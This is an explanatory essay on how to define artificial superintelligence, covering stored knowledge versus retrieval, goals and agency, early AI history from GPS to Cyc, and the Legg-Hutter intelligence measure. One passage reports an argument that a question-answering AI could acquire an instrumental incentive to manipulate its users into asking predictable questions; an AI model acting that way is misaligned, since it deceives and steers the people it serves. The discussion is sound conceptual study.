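# What artificial superintelligence would be: intelligence as an end, as a means to any purpose, and its need for stored knowledge

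## Three questions about superintelligence and the terms they need

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an artificial system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as proving theorems, diagnosing diseases or planning a budget. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly human ability across most such tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow AGI, traces discussion of generally intelligent machines back to the beginnings of AI research around 1950, and says that many of the largest AI organisations now hope to build human-level AI within a decade. People still disagree about what calling a system superintelligent implies, and an imaginary system can illustrate most of the disagreement.

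Suppose a company builds a system that can solve any well-posed problem, meaning one whose statement settles what would count as a solution. The system stores almost no facts. If a user asks for the capital of Mongolia, it has to look up the answer with a search engine, which takes about a second. If an engineer gives it the records of a failing bridge and asks for the cheapest repair that will hold for fifty years, it looks up the properties of steel, the local climate and the building code, and returns a better design than any engineering firm could have produced. It has no goals until someone gives it a task, and it never starts a project of its own. Is it superintelligent?

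The engineer with the repair plan would probably say yes. A quiz champion could reasonably object that the system knows less than a ten-year-old. Somebody else will say that a machine with no purposes is a very good tool, and that "intelligence" is the wrong word for what a tool has. All three may agree on exactly how the system behaves. The engineer is thinking about the standard of comparison, the quiz champion about stored knowledge, and the third speaker about goals, and answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

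In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) describes real disputes about AI that follow a similar pattern. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that today's language models are intelligent and understand language as people do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said that current systems are not even as smart as a household cat. Nguyen argues that "intelligence" covers several things, including knowledge, reasoning and the achievement of goals, and that people who stress different ones reach different verdicts on the same machines. This is hard to check in Hinton's case because Hinton, as Nguyen notes, does not seem to define intelligence explicitly. The two men may also simply disagree about what the machines can do. Still, the possibility that they mean different things by "intelligence" is a good reason to take the questions separately.

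### Better than whom, and at what

Narrow ability is skill in one domain or a few closely related ones. General capability is the ability to do well at many different tasks, including ones that a system's builders did not foresee. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are each superhuman in only one domain, so Genewein and colleagues count neither as a superintelligence. *AI as IA* (2025), an essay on using AI to extend human thinking, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one area and are useless outside it. Here, "superintelligence" without such a qualifier means the general kind.

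Settling which humans to compare it with is harder. Outdoing an ordinary adult is much easier than outdoing the best expert in every field, and some authors set a still higher standard, which is to outdo whole organisations of experts. The comparison also depends on equipment. The imaginary system has a search engine, and so does nearly anyone it might compete with. If it is compared with a person who has no tools, the search engine accounts for part of its advantage. Genewein and colleagues point out that human performance also changes, since people with better technology and textbooks can do more.

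The description of the imaginary system also covers only "well-posed" problems, which have a clear test of success. Much cognitive work happens before anyone has such a problem. A biologist has to choose which mechanism of a disease deserves ten years of study, and a mediator has to work out what two families are really quarrelling about. A system that is superhuman at solving well-posed problems might be quite ordinary at this kind of work.

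### Knowing a fact, finding it and using it

Gallium is a metal that melts at just under 30 °C. A chemist who knows this can state it from memory, and an engineer who never learned it can look it up in a handbook. Using the fact also requires recognizing when it matters. If a colleague proposes a gallium part for a machine that will stand in the sun, the engineer has to realize that the part will melt. A student who can recite the melting point in an examination may still fail to apply it and leave a gallium sample on a hot windowsill.

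These abilities are distinct, but they depend on one another. The engineer will open the handbook only if she suspects that a metal might melt on a summer's day, and that suspicion is itself a bit of knowledge. She must also be able to read the entry. A system that remembered nothing could not frame a search or understand the results, so the "almost" in "almost no facts" is important. Experiments would have to show how much a system must remember before it can find the rest by searching.

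The distinction has a fairly concrete counterpart in current AI. Most general systems have at their core a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text. The network consists of many simple connected units, and its parameters are mostly the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, defines parameters as numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Whatever the network has learned from its training text, which might include the melting point of gallium, is stored in the parameters. Stored knowledge therefore means the facts a system can use without consulting anything outside its parameters.

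A model also has a context, which is the text it can read while it works. The context has a limited length and holds the user's request, any documents the user has supplied, and what the model has written so far. The model can use a fact in the context even if its parameters don't store it, much as the engineer can use a fact from an open handbook.

Retrieval means fetching information from an outside source during a task. The source may be the web or, in an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company's internal database. Commonly, the model writes a search query, ordinary software runs it and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from the longer text. Retrieval does not change the model's parameters, so once the results drop out of the context, the model has to search again to use them.

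So a fact can reach a model's answer from the parameters, which is the nearest thing to knowing it, or through retrieval, which is looking it up. Neither route guarantees that the model will use the fact well. It can have the right page in its context and still reason badly from it, as the student did with the gallium.

The imaginary system relies almost entirely on retrieval, unlike existing language models. Genewein and colleagues count memory among the advantages that machines have over people, and note that present systems can already memorise large parts of the internet. But they say that even a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. If no superintelligence knows everything, the quiz champion's objection must be about how much a system needs to know, or which things.

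Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, come closer to the quiz champion's side. They argue that the path to ASI depends on the ability to build, revise and act within internal simulations of possible worlds, and they list long-term compressed memory among its core components. The imaginary system, as described, seems to lack such a memory. But a compressed memory need not hold a large number of separate facts. A system could keep a rich sense of how materials behave and still have to look up every melting point, and it isn't obvious whether such a system "remembers almost no facts" or remembers a great deal.

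### Agents and their goals

An agent is, roughly, a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of such systems, reports that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. It relies instead on loose signs of agency. An agent can reach a goal without precise instructions, affects the world with little or no human mediation, and "acts as if in the pursuit of a particular objective".

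The phrase "as if" is useful because it does not assume that a machine has mental states like a human being's, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) does not require an agent to have them either. In this usage, saying that a machine wants something means that its behaviour has a certain pattern. Whether the machine has subjective experience is a separate question.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a subgoal that helps accomplish the overall one. While the imaginary system works on the bridge, a sound repair is its final goal, and looking up the strength of steel is instrumental. A final goal need not be self-chosen. The engineer gave the system its goal,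 but the goal is final because the system does not pursue the repair for the sake of anything further.

Does a system need goals of its own to be intelligent? *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish goals". Under this definition, the goals can come from someone else, and the ability can go unused, just as a sleeping locksmith still has the ability to open locks. The definition therefore supports the sceptic who called the machine a mere tool less than it first seems to.

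Bengio and colleagues go further and treat intelligence and agency as things a designer can separate. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and attach probabilities to its answers, without acting on the world to achieve anything. Genewein and colleagues discuss "oracles", systems that could answer questions at a superintelligent level without pursuing goals of their own. The imaginary system closely resembles both, but unlike them it takes on a goal whenever a user supplies one.

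A machine with no goals may be easier to stipulate than to build. Genewein and colleagues argue that a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are pieces of text. If its only goal is to make fewer prediction errors in future, it has an incentive to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers. Influencing people then becomes an instrumental goal, even though nobody gave the system that goal.

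Some definitions of superintelligence include purposes, or at least initiative. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) describes ASI as including "autonomous self-improvements", and Yuan and Chua ask for active learning guided by objectives. A machine that sits idle until someone types a request might fail both tests, even if it designs excellent bridges. Which goals an intelligent system could have is a separate question. The best-known answer is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

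### Three senses of "intelligence is the goal"

The sentence "intelligence is the goal" can describe what the people and companies building AI are aiming at. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI, describes systems such as AGI as the professed long-term goals of many leading AI laboratories, and argues that it is valuable for the public to be able to hold the laboratories to account for these goals. Used this way, the sentence doesn't specify why a laboratory pursues intelligence. A laboratory can pursue general capability because it expects to sell it, which makes intelligence an instrumental goal for the laboratory.

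The sentence can also describe the machine's own final goal. Such a machine would pursue greater intelligence for its own sake, even when no task called for it. The closest example in Genewein and colleagues is a "knowledge-seeking" agent, which chooses the actions it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about its environment. Knowledge is not the same as intelligence, but this agent does pursue learning as an end. By contrast, an agent that improves its own software to finish the bridge design sooner pursues intelligence only as a means, and would have no reason to continue once the design was done.

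The sentence can also mean that intelligence is good in itself, so that a world with more of it is to that extent better, whatever anyone does with it. Bengio and colleagues mention people who would like superintelligent entities to replace humanity, and this belief is one reason a person might want that. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) makes a related point when it objects that the usual definitions treat intelligence as an instrumental function "rather than a mode of being". But that is a claim about what intelligence is, not about its value, and it would need a further premise to show that intelligence is good.

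Discussions of superintelligence often mix in the idea of "digital minds". One definition of the term in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* covers machines with conscious experiences and desires, whose interests could matter in their own right. If such machines existed, their experiences and desires could give people a reason to care about them even if the machines were not very intelligent.

The company behind the imaginary system shows how intelligence can be an end in one sense but not in others. Suppose its founders spent ten years and all their money on making a machine as intelligent as they could, with no particular use in mind, confident that uses would turn up. Intelligence was the aim of their project, but the machine does not pursue intelligence, or anything else, until a customer types a request. Nor need the founders value intelligence for its own sake. If a friend asks them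 whether the world is better merely for containing the machine, they may well say no, it is better for having safer bridges. Anyone who argues from a laboratory's ambitions to the motives of its machines therefore needs an extra step.

### The working definition

This report uses ASI to mean an artificial system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is close to Bostrom's definition, quoted in *AI as IA*, of an intellect that thinks far better than people in almost every field of interest. Bostrom deliberately leaves open how such an intellect works inside and whether it is conscious. Casper and colleagues use a slightly stronger definition, AI that can do *any* cognitive work far beyond human level, and warn that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent.

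The working definition does not explicitly require stored facts or goals, so it does not exclude the imaginary system outright. But the system does not clearly meet it either. Answering from memory and deciding which problem deserves attention are both cognitive tasks, and whether "nearly all" allows failure at either is a matter of judgment. The later sections test the definition on such points, starting with the researchers who set out in the 1950s to build a general problem solver.

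## From 1950 to 1991: general problem solving against stored knowledge

In the early 1950s people mostly used computers for arithmetic. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, who came together at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, thought that a machine able to process numbers could also process other symbols, and so could imitate human reasoning. Their program, the Logic Theorist, produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem on 9 August 1956, according to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), a history of Newell's research. Everything in the program was specific to one kind of logic, so the three men wanted their next program to handle many kinds of problem with the same few methods, as people seem to.

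### The General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon started work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957 and described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). Its main method was means-ends analysis. The program compared the present state with the goal and picked out the most important difference. It then applied an operator, meaning one of its available actions, that tended to reduce that difference. It repeated these steps until no difference remained.

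Laird and Rosenbloom explain the method with a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The biggest difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the operator that best reduces it is a commercial flight. But the traveller can't board a plane yet because he is not at the airport and has no ticket. GPS would treat this obstacle as a smaller problem and apply the same method to it, which might produce a still smaller problem, such as getting from the office to a taxi. When the program finds an operator it can apply immediately, it applies it and then returns to the larger problems.

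*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) traces a run of GPS on a logic problem. The program had to transform "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". One solution takes three rewrites. Swapping the two halves puts R at the end, replacing "if not P then Q" with the equivalent "P or Q" gives the right connective, and swapping P and Q completes the match. At each step, the program has to find what is still different and needs information about which rules of logic change that feature.

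The program's general core contained no such rules. Newell reports that it occupied about 4,700 words of computer memory and dealt only with abstract "objects" and "operators". To make it work on logic, programmers added a package of about 2,100 words, which included the permitted rewrites and a table connecting differences to operators. Another package, of about 900 words, let the core work on the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, in which a small boat must carry both groups across a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. These were the only two finished packages in this version of GPS.

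The goal came from outside as well. A separate part of the software, which Newell calls the Experimenter, presented GPS with each problem. GPS generated goals of its own while it worked, but they were all instrumental, like getting to the airport. Once it had transformed the formula, it had no further goal, and nothing in its design made it try to become a better problem solver. Newell, Shaw and Simon were pursuing general intelligence, partly to understand the human mind, but GPS worked only on the problems they typed in.

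Laird and Rosenbloom list several weaknesses of GPS. Parts of the program would keep pursuing an unpromising line without taking the larger problem into account. People working on logic problems would sketch a rough plan and fill in the details afterwards. The original GPS could not do this, and a later version that planned in outline was still less flexible than people were. The most serious weakness, for anyone who wanted a *general* problem solver, was that a programmer had to formulate each problem first, deciding, for example, that tickets and locations matter to the traveller and that the colour of his coat does not.

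*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, includes a puzzle that shows how much of the difficulty can lie in that first step. Two opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the rest with dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. A program that represents the problem as a search through all possible layouts faces an enormous number of them. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and opposite corners have the same colour, so no layout can cover the remaining 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Newell notes that nobody had found a reasonable way to make "find the good representation" into a problem that an AI system could tackle. GPS could begin only after a person had chosen the representation.

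Logic-based programs met a similar limit. In 1965 Alan Robinson devised resolution, a procedure that can in principle search for a proof of any statement in a standard logical language, and many researchers believed they had a general-purpose reasoning engine. According to Newell, it was clear within about five years that resolution could not prove theorems that people find hard, or handle other tasks such as planning for robots. The reaction's slogan was "uniform procedures will not work". This was a judgment about the programs of the time, and it leaves open how far a general method might get with far better guidance about where to search.

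### Good's last invention

The statistician I. J. Good meanwhile asked what would follow if machines became better than people at all such work. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Such a machine must outdo the best person at every intellectual activity, whereas the working definition of ASI requires only nearly all activities.

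Good's best-known argument is that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could presumably design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

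The first step is sound, given the definition. The explosion also requires that improvements get no harder for each new generation of machines to make, or at least not so much harder that progress stalls. Good's definition does not guarantee this. The definition also compares the machine with a single person, whereas teams and whole industries design computers. A machine could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still, for a time, add only modestly to the industry's progress.

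"Last invention" is a claim about usefulness, since people would no longer need to invent what the machine could invent for them. Good (1962) had already described the benefits he hoped for. People would educate such a machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Medicine and information retrieval would then "make giant strides every month", and machines with suitable motivation might even give political and economic advice. Because the machine would improve machines at people's request, Good didn't need to suppose that it valued intelligence for its own sake. By 1965 he was saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which treats its intelligence as a means to survival.

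Good had no doubt that the machine would have to embody memory and meaning, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, but no one did.

### Expert systems and the knowledge principle

At Stanford University, Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, drew nearly the opposite lesson, that a program's power comes from its stored knowledge. With Joshua Lederberg, Bruce Buchanan and Carl Djerassi, he built Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. Dendral was the ancestor of expert systems, which apply rules gathered from human specialists. The two camps were closer than this contrast suggests. Laird and Rosenbloom report that Feigenbaum and Buchanan got the idea of writing Dendral's knowledge as if-then rules from lectures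 that Newell gave at Stanford in 1967.

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, use one Dendral problem as their main example. The program had to work out how the atoms were joined in a compound with twenty carbons, forty-three hydrogens and one nitrogen. The table shows how many candidate structures remained as each source of information was added.

| Information added | Candidates left | Share removed at this step |
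|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 66% |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 | 91% |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 16% |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 | all but one |

With one candidate left, the quality of the search procedure no longer matters. Lenat and Feigenbaum point out that a blind search would have needed about 43 million processors to get the same speed-up. The general principles of chemistry narrowed the candidates rather little, and the specialised rules narrowed them most. The percentages depend on the order in which the information arrived, so they don't fairly measure each source's worth. The last row also relies on a magnetic resonance reading from the actual sample, which the stored rules then interpret. A chemist who knew every rule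 but had no reading could not have identified the molecule, so in modern terms Dendral combined stored knowledge with information it received during the task.

From cases like this Lenat and Feigenbaum derive the knowledge principle, which holds that a system performs at a high level mainly because of the *specific* knowledge it can apply. They describe three thresholds. Below the first, a system doesn't know enough even to state the problem. The second is the competence of an ordinary practitioner, and up to that point each added piece of knowledge helps more than the one before. The third is the level of a complete expert, after which further facts about the field rarely help. They say many useful tasks are so narrow that 50 to 1,000 rules bring a program to competence. The successful systems used correspondingly simple reasoning. Mycin, a medical program, worked backwards from possible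 conclusions through its rules, and R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation had used since 1981, worked forwards from the facts.

They also answer the objection that a clever enough searcher could do without the knowledge. A searcher must first know how to search, or know how to find out, and this regress must end in something already known. This is a good argument against a system that knows nothing, but it gives little indication of how much knowledge is needed, because the regress could end in a small amount.

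The principle is hard to refute because Lenat and Feigenbaum define knowledge so broadly. They include methods, models, metaphors, rules of thumb and even strategies for controlling a search. By that standard means-ends analysis is knowledge, so GPS could hardly be a counterexample. But the principle also claims that knowledge must be specific to a domain because general methods lose most of their power when they have to apply everywhere, and that claim could turn out false. The principle also doesn't show that a system needs an encyclopedia. A program with 500 rules about one disease has very little *stored knowledge* if the term means only facts.

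### The breadth hypothesis and Cyc

Expert systems failed badly outside their fields. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a program for diagnosing skin diseases that is applied to a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. A human specialist can fall back on layers of more general knowledge. For example, an engineer with a faulty, unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, handbook data on the components, experience with the manufacturer's other products, or an analogy with leaks in water pipes.

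This led Lenat and Feigenbaum to the breadth hypothesis, which holds that to behave intelligently in unexpected situations, a system must often fall back on increasingly general knowledge or draw analogies with specific knowledge from remote fields. They call it a hypothesis because they admit that the evidence is weaker than for the knowledge principle. Some of the evidence comes from language. The grammar of "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" doesn't settle who was flying, so a reader has to know something about statues and aeroplanes. Other evidence comes from Lenat's own learning programs. AM started with a few hundred mathematical rules of thumb and about 100 simple concepts, and its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. Both eventually ran out of discoveries. Lenat and Feigenbaum blame the small stock of initial knowledge,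 but they didn't test this directly by comparing either program with one that used the same methods and started with much more knowledge.

The Cyc project was meant to provide that larger stock. Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking less for the facts it stated than for what the writer assumed every reader already knew. For example, if a factory consumes coke to turn ore into metal, then the coke and the ore must be worth less than the metal, but an encyclopedia writer would leave that out as obvious. Cyc aimed first to store this common knowledge, which readers need to understand an encyclopedia.

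Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that fewer than a million entries, or frames, would bring a significant gain in performance, and that this would take about two hundred person-years, $50 million and a decade. Several rough calculations gave similar totals. An encyclopedia of 30,000 articles at 30 frames each gives 900,000. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky's guess of four lasting memories an hour, over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to the age of 21, gives 800,000. They planned for Cyc to learn mainly by reading after the decade of hand-coding, and then by making discoveries once it reached the edge of human knowledge. The stored knowledge was meant to speed up learning as well as improve answers.

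In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument, together with a reply by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, "The owl and the electric encyclopedia". Smith objected that they went straight from sweeping hypotheses to the details of data entry and skipped the conceptual questions in between, above all the question of what gives a system's symbols their meaning. Smith thought the meaning depends on how the system uses the symbols and on its place in the world. For example, a reader can act on the sentence "the bridge is closed today" only by knowing which bridge and which day are meant, and storing more sentences does not establish where the reader is in relation to the things those sentences describe.

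Lenat and Feigenbaum had anticipated part of this. They listed perception, movement and the representation of time, space and belief among the possible limits of their approach, and proposed to describe such things in enough detail for Cyc to understand people doing them. Smith's question was whether a description is enough, and adding more entries would not answer it. His objection is weaker against a system that has instruments and acts on their readings, as Dendral's users did for it.

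Combining separate bodies of knowledge also posed a practical problem. A program that schedules factory machines might treat each machine as a single item that is either working or broken. If someone drills a hole through a machine's base plate, people see that it can still mill large parts but that small ones may fall through. The scheduling program has no way to represent the hole. Lenat and Feigenbaum reasonably use this case to argue for breadth, but it equally supports Newell's point about representation. The program needs a different way of describing the machine, which a million facts in the old format would not provide.

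### Newell's knowledge level

In a 1980 address, Newell tried to explain what it means for a system to know something. He published the address as a paper in 1982 (Basden, *The Knowledge Level*, 2001). Engineers can describe one computer at several levels, such as electrical circuits, logic operations or the symbols of a program. Newell proposed another level above these, the knowledge level, at which an observer describes a system only by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows. Basden's example is Prospector, an expert system for geology. "Prospector found molybdenum deposits" is a description at the knowledge level, while "Prospector used probabilistic reasoning" is one at the level of symbols.

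The principle of rationality is the law that predicts behaviour at this level: if an agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. People rely on this all the time. Someone who says "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars" is predicting what a mechanic will do without a theory of the mechanic's brain. Newell treats goals and knowledge as separate components, and the principle does not specify what the goals should be. It also leaves many choices open, such as when two goals conflict, and Newell concluded that no extension of it could settle them all.

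The knowledge level is an idealisation, because real systems often fail to use what they know. Newell's last book, *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), measures intelligence by that gap, so a system is intelligent to the degree that it uses all the knowledge it has to pursue its goals. Failing to use a fact it has is a failure of intelligence, whereas failing because it lacks the fact is a failure of knowledge. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) presents the book as the record of thirty years' progress towards a general theory of mind.

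Suppose a woman has to be at a hospital across a river by nine o'clock, and a system has ten facts, including that the bridge is closed, that a ferry leaves at eight and takes half an hour, that her walk to the dock takes twenty minutes, and that the hospital is beside the landing stage. The system draws every useful conclusion from these facts and tells her to leave home by 7:40 and expect to arrive at 8:30. A second system holds a million facts, including these ten, but cannot combine any two. It can tell her when the ferry leaves and how long the walk takes, but not when to set out.

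By Newell's measure, the first system is perfectly intelligent and the second does badly. But if the woman asks about a train or mentions that she is feeling faint, the first system cannot help her. It would be strange to call that system superintelligent, and it does not meet the working definition. Newell's measure covers one component of superintelligence, and a very simple device can score highly on it.

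The two systems also face jobs of very different size. Ten facts make 45 pairs, few enough to check by hand, but a million facts make about 500 billion (Lenat and Feigenbaum, who count both orders, say a trillion), not counting combinations of three. No system could examine them all for each question, so one with a large memory must be able to tell which facts are likely to matter. Using a large store well is therefore much better evidence of intelligence than using a small one perfectly.

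### Preparation and deliberation

In the same book Newell described two ways a system can reach a good response. It can use preparation, which means storing the answer or much of it in advance, or deliberation, which means searching for the answer when the problem arises. Within limits, a designer can use more of one and less of the other and get the same performance. Lenat and Feigenbaum likewise described a continuum from already knowing a solution to being able to search for it, with observation in the middle.

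In chess, stored knowledge can take the place of search. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves at each turn. Looking four moves ahead means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play, and a computer 30 times as fast could look only one move further in the same time. If stored knowledge could safely rule out all but three moves at each turn, the original computer could look twelve moves ahead with less work than before, examining 3¹², or 531,441, lines. Lenat and Feigenbaum argue more generally that faster hardware cuts the work by a constant factor, whereas knowledge may reduce the exponent.

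The history of chess programs gives less support to the value of knowledge. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program in 1957 and 1958 that chose moves by rules of thumb, as human players do, and Laird and Rosenbloom say that it never did remarkably well. While studying the game, Newell noticed that only between 4,000 and 5,000 different legal moves can ever arise in it. That was too many to store in 1958. Twenty years later, a chance conversation about the number led to hardware that held all of them and tested them in parallel against the position on the board. This hardware became the move generator of HiTech, a strong chess machine. The designers used preparation to make deliberation faster, but the table they stored held only the moves that the rules permit, with no knowledge of which moves are good.

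Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that a large enough gain in speed could reach a fixed target, such as beating every human chess player, without their principles. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion in 1997, mainly by very fast search. But Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that search takes ever more computation on open-ended problems, and that experiments can be slow however fast the computer is. They remarked that a million people working in parallel would not find a cure for cancer in a fifth of a second.

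### What the results supported

GPS showed that a program can separate its method from its subject matter, and its way of turning an obstacle into a subgoal became a standard part of AI planning systems. It was also a theory of human thinking, and Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, says that Newell and Simon's approach dominated research on problem solving for more than three decades. But two small sets of carefully prepared problems could not have shown that GPS was generally capable.

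The expert systems had better practical results. R1 configured computers commercially, and by 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum could cite over a thousand profitable systems. These systems were competent only in narrow fields, so they support the knowledge principle within single fields but are little evidence about general capability. Cyc was meant to supply the broad knowledge they lacked, but it fell behind schedule, and decades later people were still writing much of its knowledge by hand. This is strong evidence against Cyc's plan for acquiring broad knowledge, but much weaker evidence against the claim that such knowledge is useful, especially since language models later acquired a great deal of it from text.

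Lenat and Feigenbaum described a more modest design, a "botanists' workstation" with a layer of very general knowledge, the main ideas of botany, and methods for retrieving details from online databases. This is fairly close to the imaginary system that looks up nearly everything, except that it also has enough common knowledge to make sense of what it finds. They estimated that it would need 20 to 50 per cent of common knowledge, or about 200,000 to 500,000 entries. They based this estimate on the assumption that useful analogies are spread evenly over everything people know, which they admitted was quite possibly false.

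## From 2000 to 2015: intelligence as success across many environments

Lenat and Feigenbaum also defined intelligence briefly as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense space of possibilities. This is one of about seventy definitions that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered from reference works, psychologists and AI researchers. The definitions vary widely. One psychologist defined intelligence as the capacity to inhibit an instinctive adjustment, and another as whatever intelligence tests measure. But Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence is a property of an agent that interacts with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features to define intelligence as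 "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence*, from January 2026, still discusses this as a candidate for a universal definition.

Legg and Hutter defend the definition at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from ten definitions that they think take a similar perspective, so part of the agreement among them comes from the selection. Many experts instead define intelligence by a list of abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter don't, because they regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and a machine might get the same effect from abilities that people lack. A definition from 1921 equates intelligence with the capacity for knowledge plus the knowledge a person already has. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent, and answer that knowledge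 is not enough unless the agent can use it for some purpose.

### From the definition to a formula

To turn the definition into a score, Legg and Hutter describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

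The score, known as the Legg-Hutter measure, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, so its inner workings don't matter. Each μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, including ones with random events, in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and Υ is the resulting score.

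K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short program can print it in a loop, whereas a long record of coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The score weights each environment by 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but they know of no serious foundation for believing that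 simpler environments are more likely to be real. Legg and Hutter need some unequal weighting because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, but that requirement alone does not justify favoring simplicity.

Some skills don't fit this scheme well. Ng (2025) points out in *On the Definition of Intelligence* that a program that generates images often has no clear environment, goal or reward. A tester could reward the program for each picture that a panel of judges accepts, but the score would then depend on the judges.

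### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist collects the full reward in environment A and nothing elsewhere. A generalist collects 0.7 in each.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 6 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | 0.23 |

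The specialist wins narrowly because its one skill happens to be in the simplest environment. A specialist in C would score only 0.016. Legg and Hutter treat the chess computer Deep Blue as roughly this kind of specialist, since chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue could do nothing else. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten.

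But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a different programming language has a short command for something that B needs and no such command for A, so that K is now 4 for A and 2 for B. The specialist's total falls to 0.0625 while the generalist's stays at 0.23, so the ranking reverses although neither agent behaves differently.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. A program in one general-purpose language can translate programs from another, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any K. These extra bits hardly matter for very long descriptions, but in the score, two extra bits cut a weight to a quarter, which is enough to reverse the order in the toy case. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the languages were simple.

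Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be when nothing restricts the choice of language. They used a slightly different version of the measure, which discounts later rewards. In some environments, the first action determines all later rewards, with one choice bringing the full reward forever and the other bringing nothing. Some language gives one such environment 99.9 per cent of the weight and leaves 0.1 per cent for all the others. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, regardless of what it could have done later. Leike and Hutter proved more generally that for any behaviour a program can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a language in which that behaviour scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

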